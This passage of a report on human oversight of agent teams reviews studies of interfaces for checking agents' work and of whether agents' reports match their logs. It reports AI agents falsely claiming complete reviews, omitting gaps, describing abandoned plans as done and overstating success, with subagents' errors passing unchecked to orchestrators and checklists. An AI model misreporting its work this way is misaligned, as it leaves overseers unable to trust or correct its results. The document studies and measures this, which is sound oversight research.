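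Outside the EU, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in 2026. Mitchell and colleagues cite it for its guidance on human approvals and interventions, but they complain that governance frameworks in general offer little on whether overseers can realistically do what is asked of them at each decision.

### What only the user knows

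Often only the user can say whether the agents did what they wanted. When people disagreed about which aquarium ticket price to use, none of them was wrong, and an engineer with the full log couldn't have settled the disagreement. Passi and Singh accept that what counts as a failure depends on the field, the task and the person. A specialist could discover that an agent used the price for ten users, but the manager knows that her company is about to hire 20 more people. If a specialist checked the work instead of her, the company would catch more technical errors but miss more misunderstandings.

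If the user handled only the goal and the result, and specialists handled everything in between, the specialists would face some business decisions. For example, whether last year's price is good enough for a first comparison depends on how the company will use the memo, so the specialist would have to recognise the question and take it to the manager.

Specialists are also scarce, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves treat expert attention as a limited resource. At the speed of the experts who marked failed runs for Who&When, a specialist with a 35-hour week could read all the jobs of fewer than three managers. Reading one job in ten would take 81 minutes a week per manager, so the specialist could serve about 26. Routine checks may be quicker than finding the exact step at fault, but runs that last for hours may take longer to check. Either way, sampling would show the company how often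 its agents fail but leave only the manager to read the other nine jobs in ten.

The recommendations also assume an organisation of some size. A freelancer who uses Cowork is both the user and the deployer. She has no employer to give her time or authority, and as a monthly subscriber she is unlikely to negotiate audit rights with Anthropic. She depends almost entirely on the builder's defaults, such as what the agents may do without asking, which records the product keeps and how clearly it shows them.

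## Which displays help people find errors

A display for someone who receives finished work from agents should, above all, help her notice when the result is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people finished runs, asking whether each result is right, and counting the correct answers. Some of the runs should contain no errors. Otherwise someone who distrusts every result gets a perfect score, and a display that only makes people more suspicious appears to improve their judgement.

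Few researchers have tested which displays help people find errors in agents' work. Most of their studies had 12 to 36 participants, nearly all of whom already used AI agents or could program.

### Errors that got past the ordinary trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues began with Magentic-UI's existing display, which lists the plan, each action and summaries of groups of actions beside screenshots of the browser. Twelve employees of a large technology firm ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. One of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart went wrong, as did five of ten attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site and ten of 12 attempts at the aquarium calculation.

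The errors were small. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The log showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. On the recipe site, the agent usually failed to scroll down to an appetizer section whose heading it could already see, and a list of actions doesn't show that kind of omission.

Several participants looked mainly at the final result, or opened the trace only if something in the result seemed wrong. This is a sensible way to save time, but it can't catch an error that leaves the result looking right. One participant noticed that the agent had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial website, but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." A clearer display wouldn't have helped, because the participant had already seen the problem.

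### Flowchart, citations or specification

The second study compared the flowchart, citation and specification summaries. Twelve employees, eight of them from the first study, used each summary to judge three finished runs, two with a wrong answer and one with a right answer. They could open the full trace at any time.

| Summary | Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | Correct judgements when the answer was right | Average time per run |
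|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6 min 31 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6 min 30 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8 min 45 s |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each summary had its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier errors. With only two wrong runs per summary, one obvious mistake could produce most of the difference. For several tasks, the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement.

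Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". People probably make this mistake most with the flowchart, because it shows little besides the agent's steps.

Evidence could also falsely reassure people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display showed the information they would have relied on themselves. Others didn't open all the screenshots when several supported the same point.

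Yet the agent's process sometimes revealed an error. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the author of a review had a child, which the question required. People using the specification went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. These returns to the details may partly explain both the specification's success and the extra time it took.

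Participants seemed aware of this trade-off. On average, they liked the full trace least of the four displays, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well each helped with checking put the full trace first and the flowchart last.

### More confidence without more errors caught

The third study was a fairer comparison. The researchers built an improved specification into the trace and tested this new display with 12 new employees of a large technology firm, all with some experience of agents. Each person judged four runs with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. They had about five minutes per run and could use a browser. Half of the agents' answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays.

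Participants judged 35 of the 48 runs correctly (73%) with the ordinary trace and 37 (77%) with the new display. This small gain probably didn't come from finding more errors. The published averages are consistent with participants catching 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The two extra correct judgements would then have come from accepting two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace.

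People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271, but the study was so small that the difference could be due to chance. The change in how confident they felt, rated from 1 to 7, was more worrying.

| Judgement | Confidence with the ordinary trace | Confidence with the new display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
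| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer felt much less sure of it when it was wrong than when it was right. A purchasing manager could therefore forward the memos she felt sure about and ask a colleague to check the rest. With the new display, people felt about equally sure whether the answer they accepted was right or wrong, so the same policy would do little good. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on about 11 wrongly accepted answers per display, but a false sense of security is a serious enough risk that even an imprecise estimate deserves attention.

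The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers wrote the entries from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. Participants often checked the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere. One participant said they could "shut [their] brain off" when using these systems.

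HANSEL, the tool that shows the live web pages behind an agent's answer, had a similar effect. When Zhang and colleagues tested it with 14 people at a university, average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. Participants gave the right final answer in 75% of trials with the ordinary chat window and 82% with HANSEL, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, they corrected it in 17 of 28 trials (61%) with the chat window and 19 of 28 (68%) with HANSEL.

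The recordings suggest that HANSEL saved time because participants did less searching of their own. With the chat window, they often repeated the agent's search in their own browser, whereas with HANSEL they completed half of the correct trials without leaving the tool. This also meant they lost an independent check on the agent's work. Some mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions and didn't examine whether those actions were right.

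A display that saves a quarter of the time without making people less accurate is still worth having. But employers shouldn't assume that users who feel more confident are catching more errors. Both research teams suggest trying designs that require people to examine a particular piece of evidence before accepting an answer. For the vendor memo, the software might require the manager to enter how many users the third price covers, which she can find only by opening the pricing page.

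### What people saw in diagrams of finished runs

Trace2Flow reported a more encouraging result. Wu and colleagues recruited 20 people aged 18 to 32 who used AI agents at least weekly. Seven had also recently built or edited workflows in tools such as n8n. Each person reviewed two or three runs by a single agent, at least one with the diagram and one without. With or without the diagram, they saw the user's prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress and the output.

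Participants judged the run correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it. They also understood the work better with the diagram, recalling more of the agent's main steps (94% versus 78%) and answering more questions about the process correctly (82% versus 57%).

The benefit varied a lot from task to task.

| Task | What went wrong | Correct without the diagram | Correct with the diagram |
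|---|---|---|---|
| Screen CVs | The agent treated a fictional place as a real location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books | The prompt left out the separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Record customer reviews | The agent read the existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

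In the book task, the diagram had branches for the first and second sheets but none for the third. One participant noticed and said, "There should be a third branch." In the news task, the arrows led to the wrong places. Both mistakes were in the prompt, which the agent had followed. So the diagram helped people catch errors in the instructions as well as errors by the agent, which matters for overseers who write their own requests.

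The diagram for the customer reviews also contained a clue, because no arrow led from the existing reviews to the step that chose which ones to add. Four of the six people who had the diagram overlooked it. A missing arrow between two boxes seems to be harder to notice than a missing branch when the task calls for three sheets. In the CV task, the diagram was almost no help because the error lay in how the agent read one CV.

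Every run in this study contained an error, so the results can't show how often the diagram would lead people to reject good work. Some of the improvement could have come from general suspicion, but probably not all of it, because 70% of the participants who found the errors in the news and book tasks said the diagram had helped them notice the problem.

### Comparing one source with another

Wu and colleagues also watched recordings of people reviewing the runs. How people used the information mattered at least as much as which display they had.

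| What the participant did | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No visible checking | 0 of 3 |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the diagram | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at the output and the diagram separately | 4 of 8 |
| Compared different sources with one another | 17 of 23 |

Cross-checking meant comparing sources, for example the prompt with the finished spreadsheet, or the output with the result of rerunning one step. It led to a correct judgement in 11 of 13 sessions with the diagram and 6 of 10 without it. So people can benefit from cross-checking even when the software shows them very little about the process.

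People who looked only at the output tended to check that it was complete. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and concluded the task had worked. The same person compared this to reading a bank statement, where you assume the summary is correct without checking every entry. Another participant didn't check the final sheet because it was too long.

These figures don't prove that cross-checking caused the better judgements. Nobody told participants how to review the runs, so those who compared sources may have been more careful people, or may have started comparing because they already suspected something. An experiment could test this by teaching cross-checking to a random half of the participants.

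Cross-checking takes little enough effort to try in the meantime. The purchasing manager can take one price from the memo, open the page it came from and compare both with what she asked for. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States, many of whom said they already do something similar by comparing AI output with other online sources. However, keeping this habit up through 30 memos a week is harder than reporting it in a survey.

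### Why flowcharts failed in one study and helped in another

The results of the second Microsoft study and Trace2Flow conflict less than they seem to. The flowchart had the worst results in the Microsoft study, while Trace2Flow's diagram doubled the number of correct judgements.

For one thing, the two diagrams were tested against different alternatives. The Microsoft flowchart was tested against two other summaries, and everyone could open the full trace. Trace2Flow's diagram was tested against a chat window that showed only a progress checklist and the output. A diagram can be better than a chat window and still be worse than a list of requirements with evidence.

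Trace2Flow's boxes also revealed more, since users could inspect and rerun each step, while the Microsoft flowchart offered only screenshots.

The kind of error probably mattered most. Diagrams show where data goes, so they can expose a missing branch or a wrong destination. Most of the Microsoft tasks required a fact or a calculation from the web, and a wrong figure inside a step doesn't change the diagram. The fictional town in the CV was an error of this kind, and Trace2Flow's diagram barely helped there either.

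This explanation is an inference from small studies with different tasks, agents and participants. To test it properly, researchers would have to show comparable people the same runs, with both kinds of error, in each display. The customer review case fits the explanation imperfectly, because the error was in the structure and most people still missed it.

Two other experiments favour diagrams. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested VibeTrace, a tool that draws a coding agent's actions as a flow from the request to the outcome. Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered questions about what an agent had done and where errors had occurred. With the diagrams, they got 95% right and took an average of 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the agent's ordinary logs. VibeTrace also colours failed actions red, but this helps only with failures that the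 software has detected. If an agent read the wrong price without causing a software error, that action would not be marked.

In the larger experiment, reported in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates checked a language model's solutions to school mathematics problems. It didn't involve agents. Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats. Students who saw a diagram judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those who saw plain text. However, nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%. How often students found the exact faulty step is more informative, and they did so in 85% of cases with the diagram and 66% with plain text.

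These diagrams showed the values and calculations themselves, so errors in the content were visible. Another group saw the solution as text, one step at a time, with the important numbers in colour. They found the faulty step in 79% of cases, and the differences between the interactive formats were small enough to be due to chance. The colours and the slower pace may have helped as much as the boxes and arrows.

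For the vendor comparison, a box labelled "find price" should therefore also show the price, the number of users it covers and the page it came from. The manager could then check in one place both what the agents found and how they found it.

### Checks that could not have found the error

People can work hard at checking and still miss an error. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each person completed six short programming tasks with one coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, and in two it failed a set of automatic checks, which made the problem obvious. In the other two, the code passed the checks but contained a silent error. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

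Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks, so laziness doesn't explain the errors they left unfixed. Often the extra work couldn't have revealed the error.

One task was to add up each member's charges and subtract any refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. A person could find this error by entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund for the same member, because the total should be zero and the faulty code gives $50. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal it.

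Across all the tasks, participants tested something relevant to the requirements in 40 of the 71 cases. In 35 of these, the test produced evidence of the error. Participants misread that evidence in five cases and recognised the error in the other 30, fixing it in 26. They fixed two more silent errors by other means, such as reading the code directly.

An overseer without technical training could think of the refund test, because it requires knowledge of billing, not Python. She would need an interface where she could enter the two amounts and see the total. This may be a more promising use of her expertise than judging whether a description of the code sounds right.

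### Why feeling sure is a poor guide

Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had succeeded. In 34 of 43 failures with silent errors (79%), the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. The share of people who fixed the error ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest, but average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 across the six tasks.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the silent errors before this feedback and 51% after it. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant, and participants interpreted the results better. Practice with the tasks may explain part of this improvement. Their average confidence on tasks with silent errors barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09, even though many had just learned that they had missed something.

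People were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen participants caught one silent error and missed the other. They rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task where they caught the error. The ratings were useful only for comparing a person's checking with their own usual habits, since people who generally rated themselves higher weren't generally more thorough. An employer who now asks an overseer whether she is sure a memo is right might therefore learn more by asking whether she checked it more or less carefully than usual.

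Time was another useful sign of whether participants had fixed the silent error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time without typing when they succeeded, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so an employer who measured oversight by counting clicks would be misled. Eye tracking and heart-rate data didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

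A visible failure may make people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. When a silent error came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they fixed it in one of 11. But those 11 cases came from only six people, and overall, participants did no better on silent errors after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, planting one wrong price a month would probably make overseers more alert for only a memo or two.

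### Programming skill and experience with agents

More skilled programmers fixed more silent errors. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced, and everyone rated their own skill. The beginners' figure amounts to about two successes in 12 tasks, and one more would have raised it to 25%. The trend is plausible, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

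People who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI were not measurably more thorough or more successful than people who rarely did. A study of 36 people could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is still a reason to doubt that overseers will learn to catch errors simply by using agents every day. Users can't learn from an agent's silent error unless someone later discovers it.

Less experienced programmers also weren't correspondingly less confident. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a related pattern among scientists who program with AI, whose ways of checking varied little with programming experience. Just over half of their accounts mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. But less experienced programmers rated the AI tool above themselves, while more experienced ones did the opposite.

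These findings suggest that skill affects how well people choose what to check and interpret the results more than whether they check at all. If so, reminding beginners to "always review the output" won't help much, because they already do. They need to know what could have gone wrong. According to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), less experienced developers report both the greatest gains from coding agents and the greatest difficulty reviewing the agents' work.

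An office worker is hard to place on this scale because the participants' skill was in the subject of the task, programming. Many jobs involve checking both code and work in the person's own subject. A purchasing manager who checks a list of vendors is an expert in her subject and may do as well as the advanced programmers did in theirs. If she has to check a program the agents wrote to calculate the totals, she is worse placed than the beginners, who could at least read simple code.

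### How few participants were untrained

None of these studies tells us directly how untrained overseers would perform.

| Study | What people checked | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three studies | Magentic-UI's work with a browser, code and files | 12 employees of a large technology firm in each study, all with some experience of agents |
| Wu and colleagues | One agent's office tasks | 20 people who used agents at least weekly |
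| Dissanayake and colleagues | One coding agent's programs | 36 people who knew at least basic Python |
| *From Watching to Steering* | A coding agent's actions | 20 people with experience of coding agents |
| Zhang and colleagues | One web agent's answers | 14 people at a university, seven from fields outside computing and engineering |
| Zhou and colleagues | A language model's mathematics, with no agent | 125 undergraduates |

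The HANSEL study's participants were the most like untrained overseers, but at most seven of the 14 had neither a technical background nor experience with agents. All 14 had used chatbots.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) comes closer to ordinary office work. Its 16 participants, all Excel users aged 21 to 31, reviewed the work of a spreadsheet agent. The researchers recruited them through university departments and professional networks in financial analytics, management and computer science. Three-quarters of them used language models often or always, and 69% said they checked AI calculations by hand, so they may have been more watchful than most office workers.

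Most of the large samples of ordinary people in this field come from the experiments on debate, which didn't involve agents' work. No published study appears to have counted the errors that people with no technical training find in finished work from a team of agents.

Even a study with the right participants could overestimate how well people find errors. In the controlled experiments on agents' work, at least half of the results that people judged contained an error, and participants knew their task was to judge them. In ordinary work, errors are rarer and overseers have other things to do, so they would probably be less alert.

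## Whether the simplified view matches what the agents did

Even an alert overseer will go wrong if the display misdescribes the work. The memo might leave out something the purchasing manager needs to know, such as by giving one vendor's price without mentioning that a subagent took it from an archived page. It might also report something that didn't happen, such as that the agents confirmed every price on the vendor's own website, when the log shows they opened only three of the four sites.

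The memo can also describe the plan instead of what the agents actually did. The orchestrator might plan to research each vendor separately, but the agents copy figures from a comparison website. A memo that describes four separate pieces of research would then be false, and the manager would be unlikely to suspect it because it matches what she expected.

### Plans, logs and reports from 5,851 coding sessions

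Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured these faults in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. They sorted the agents' 355,942 actions into six types, such as reading a file, writing one, running a program or fetching something from the internet. An AI model then picked out the steps mentioned in the plans and reports, and software sorted these steps into the same types.

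Let P be the steps in the plan, L the actions in the log and R the steps in the report. LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the largest number of steps that two sequences share in the same order, even if other steps come in between. |P|, |L| and |R| are the lengths of the sequences. The three measures are:

omission = 1 − (actions in L that the report refers to ÷ |L|)

divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

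repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|

Omission is the share of the agent's actions that the report doesn't refer to. Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log.

Suppose an agent plans to fetch the vendors' prices, read the current contract, run a cost calculation and write a memo. It never opens the contract or runs the calculation, but it still mentions the calculation in its report.

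| Record | Steps |
|---|---|
| Plan | fetch, read, run, write |
| Log | fetch, fetch, fetch, fetch, write, fetch, write, write |
| Report | fetch, run, write |

The report's claims match two of the eight actions, one fetch and one write, so omission is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The plan and the log share "fetch, write", so divergence is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. All three steps in the report appear in the plan in that order, but only two appear in the log, so repair is 3/3 − 2/3 = 0.33.

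In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, meaning reports referred to about one action in eleven. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had an AI model try to reconstruct each log's mix of actions from the report alone. It scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Reports omitted about as much whether or not the developer later had to correct the agent's work, with a difference of only 1.6 percentage points.

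### Why leaving things out isn't the same as deceiving

Much of the 0.906 omission score comes from the reports being short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match at most one action, so a four-claim report on 59 actions scores at least 0.93, even if one claim accurately covers 20 of them. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log and would save the manager no reading.

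An omission is a fault when the missing information would have changed the reader's judgement. It doesn't matter to the manager if the memo leaves out the 15 times an agent scrolled down a page, but it does matter if the memo leaves out the archived price. Both omissions count equally in the omission score. The score also can't show that an agent meant to hide anything, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich make no claims about intent.

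A report can mislead without containing a false statement. In one test by Smyth and colleagues, GPT-5.6-terra reviewed a payments program before its release and reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file only converts it into a form the computer can run. A manager who read "all 221" would naturally assume that the agent had opened every file, but it had never opened 85 of them.

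### How reports drift back to the plan

Of the 5,851 sessions, 2,646 had a log and a plan that could be compared. On average, the agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the work when the agent departed further from its plan, so these departures needn't worry an overseer. Agents often learn something halfway through that makes the original plan a poor one.

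A report may describe the original plan even when the agents did something else. The repair score measures how much more a report resembles the plan than the log. Its median was zero, so reports were not generally closer to the plan. But the score rose as execution departed from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Reports tended to be closer to the log when agents followed their plans exactly, and closer to the abandoned plan when agents departed from it furthest.

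Part of this pattern follows from the formula. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, every planned step is also in the log, so the log must match the report at least as well as the plan does, and repair cannot be positive. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the length of the three records, but that doesn't remove this effect. The correlation therefore probably overstates how strongly reports drift, though repair was positive in 39% of the 2,327 sessions that had all three records.

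The action types are also coarse. Fetching vendor A's price and fetching vendor C's price both count as "fetch", so the scores can't show whether an agent visited both sites or visited one of them twice.

A report that matches the plan is weak evidence that the work went as planned, because an agent wrote both. A manager who approved a four-step plan and gets a report of the same four steps may feel reassured, but she needs evidence from the log to tell whether the steps took place.

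### The AI judge that was too generous

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count the claims that the log didn't support. When a claim named a file or a command, rule-based software could often search the log for it. An AI model decided the cases that the rules couldn't settle, which were about half of the total.

To test the AI model, a human coder judged 99 of the same claims without seeing its verdicts.

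| | AI model: supported | AI model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human coder: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human coder: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The AI model judged 66 of the agent's claims to be supported, while the human coder judged only 36 to be. They agreed on 56% of the claims, and their agreement score was 0.185, not far above chance. In one session, the agent reported that it had created a request to merge its changes into the project. In the log, it looked at earlier test results and read files, but ran no command that would have created the request.

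The AI model judged 35.3% of all claims in the study to be unsupported. Because it was so lenient, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich treat that figure as a lower bound and draw no conclusions from it. The human coder's figures don't give a general rate either, because the 99 claims were sampled in set proportions from each of the AI model's verdict categories.

This failed check matters for any product that uses an AI model to compare reports with logs, because a lenient model would put ticks beside many claims that a careful reader would reject.

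### Agents that said they had read everything

Smyth and colleagues' test, OverclaimBench, relies less on an AI model's judgement because software works out which files the agents opened. Its five tasks are auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a company's computing infrastructure, deciding whether a payments program is ready for release, checking mathematical proofs, and turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief. Each task has between 100 and 519 files to review.

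Smyth and colleagues ran eight commercial models in their developers' own coding tools and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs. Nothing stopped the agents from finishing. The files were small enough for each commercial model to handle at once, and the instructions put no pressure on the agents to hide anything. The agents also had to explain what their review had covered.

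In 774 runs (67.9%), the agent didn't open every file it was supposed to review. Of these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading.

| What the report said about an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported reading all 240 in full. In the planning task, the closest to ordinary office work, Grok-4.6 opened 106 of 519 files but claimed to have read every ticket, history and linked record. It missed a customer data leak and a backup that had been failing for weeks, both described in files it hadn't opened.

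The models' reports were misleading in different ways. Claude Opus 5 made a false claim in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews and disclosed that the review was incomplete in the other 25. Grok-4.6 made a false claim in only eight of 82, but did not disclose that the review was incomplete in 54. A checker that looks only for false statements would therefore miss most of Grok's misleading reports.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, about 1.8 times the rate for agents that had opened every file (32.4%). The ratio is approximate because it combines tasks of different difficulty. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), but their users knew that the review was incomplete. In one run, Opus 5 said how many proofs it had read line by line and called the 113 unread ones in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you". A user could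 then ask it to read the rest.

These rates would be too pessimistic for a comparison of four vendors. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require long, thorough reading, partly because smaller collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. But long jobs are the ones people most want to delegate and are least likely to check themselves. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models.

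### What happened when agents had to use subagents

Smyth and colleagues tested whether dividing the files among subagents gets everything read, using three Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5) and three versions of GPT-5.6. Each model did each of the five tasks 20 times with instructions to use subagents for substantial parts of the work, and 20 times with instructions to do everything itself. The files and the rest of the instructions were identical. All 600 runs in the first group used subagents, and none of the 600 in the second did.

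| Result | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files opened, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |

With all six models, teams opened more files, read more of them and found more defects than agents working alone. But when a team's review was still incomplete, the team almost never disclosed this in its report. Fable 5 left 57 reviews incomplete when working alone and misled the user about 37 of them. With subagents, it left only 22 incomplete but misled the user about all 22. The GPT models rarely disclosed gaps, whether they worked alone or with subagents.

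Among the teams' incomplete reviews, the share with a false claim of completeness fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, while the share with no mention of what was missing rose from about 20% to 44%.

One likely reason is that the orchestrator often had no record of what was skipped. An agent working alone has a record of every file it opened, but an orchestrator usually gets only a summary from each subagent. If a subagent skips four files and doesn't mention it, the orchestrator can't disclose the omission. The gaps may also have differed between the two conditions. Subagents probably closed many of the large gaps that an agent working alone would have noticed and reported, leaving smaller ones that are easier to overlook.

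Misleading reports fell from 46% of all runs to 31% with teams, so the rise from 80.7% to 93.8% doesn't mean that users are worse off with them. Among reports that admitted no gap, the share that concealed one also fell, from 52% when agents worked alone to 31% when they used subagents. That is still far too high for a manager to treat the absence of a warning as proof that the agents read everything.

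### Faults that users caught

OverclaimBench tests only claims about which files an agent read. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of claims from real work. Its sessions come from SWE-chat, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used, so the two studies aren't independent evidence about how agents behave elsewhere. The users were developers who had agreed to share their logs from public projects.

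They started with cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the original request and the record of the work, and accepted later tests as evidence only if the tests were run on the same version under the same conditions. This left 339 classifiable claims, which two authors coded independently. They distinguished 11 types of fault in four groups.

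| Group | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything, but the page still asked for 100 results |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The report gave 14 open to-do items when the folder contained ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one component for a missing sound without isolating it as the cause |
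| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent changed a list on the settings page and reported the change for a different part of the program |

(Some claims had more than one fault, so the shares add up to more than 100%.)

Most of these agents had done real work. In one case, the agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to the wrong copy of the project, so the request the user wanted to update hadn't changed. Every action in the log was genuine, so a view that only confirmed the tests and the upload would have made the false report more convincing.

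These cases over-represent errors that users noticed. To estimate how common unfaithful claims are overall, Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from a separate random sample of sessions. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%), and three or more in 57. One author annotated the reports and another verified the annotations. Some claims remained unresolved because the records were incomplete, so the true share could be higher.

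They also built FaithDetector, an AI checker that runs on GPT-6 Astra and looks for the faults they had found. It receives the report and the log up to that point, picks out the claims it can check and quotes evidence for each verdict. They compared it with GPT-6 Astra given only the log, the report and a request to find unfaithful claims.

| Checker | Unfaithful claims it caught | Flags that were justified |
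|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |

This is much better than the lenient AI judge in the earlier study and suggests that the instructions given to a checker matter a great deal. But Yang and colleagues warn that their annotations may share the detector's errors, and the test covered only claims they had identified and could resolve.

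An untrained overseer could check only some of the flags. In one case, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the user had to press a "Load more" button, which anyone could confirm by opening the page. In another case, an agent claimed that an installation command had created a file, as the command normally does. The annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't checked afterwards. Someone who doesn't know what the command does couldn't tell that this was a false alarm.

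### From a subagent's claim to a green tick

Yang and colleagues don't examine the summaries that subagents send to orchestrators, leaving that for future work, and OverclaimBench compares only the final report with the files opened. An error could travel through a team if, for example, a subagent can't load vendor C's pricing page, finds an archived copy, and sends the orchestrator the message "Vendor C's current price is $40 per user". The orchestrator gets similar messages about the other vendors and writes that the team collected current prices from all four. An AI model then turns the report into a checklist, with a green tick beside "current prices".

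Only the subagent made a false statement. The orchestrator correctly summarised its messages, as did the model that turned the report into a checklist. A diagram wouldn't help either, because the box for vendor C would show that a subagent had run and returned a price. The error gets harder to see at each stage because the subagent never passes on the date on the archived page, which could have revealed it.

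The developers of these models acknowledge parts of this problem. Anthropic, for example, admits that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims unchecked. Smyth and colleagues also note that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that testers found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. If a subagent does that, its message to the orchestrator won't contain the doubt that might have prompted a check.

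An orchestrator did better in one of the release reviews. Fable 5 divided 221 files among six subagents and reported that it had then rechecked every serious finding against the source. The team had read every line, and the report included all four planted defects. Rechecking serious findings is worthwhile, but it can't reveal a problem that a subagent failed to report.

The last stage, from the report to the tick, resembles the experiments Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran with Magentic-UI. A requirement got a tick whenever the agent reported in its trace that it had met the requirement, even if the researchers knew otherwise. This was realistic because a product would normally have only the trace as evidence. One participant complained that a tick made the system look "100% confident".

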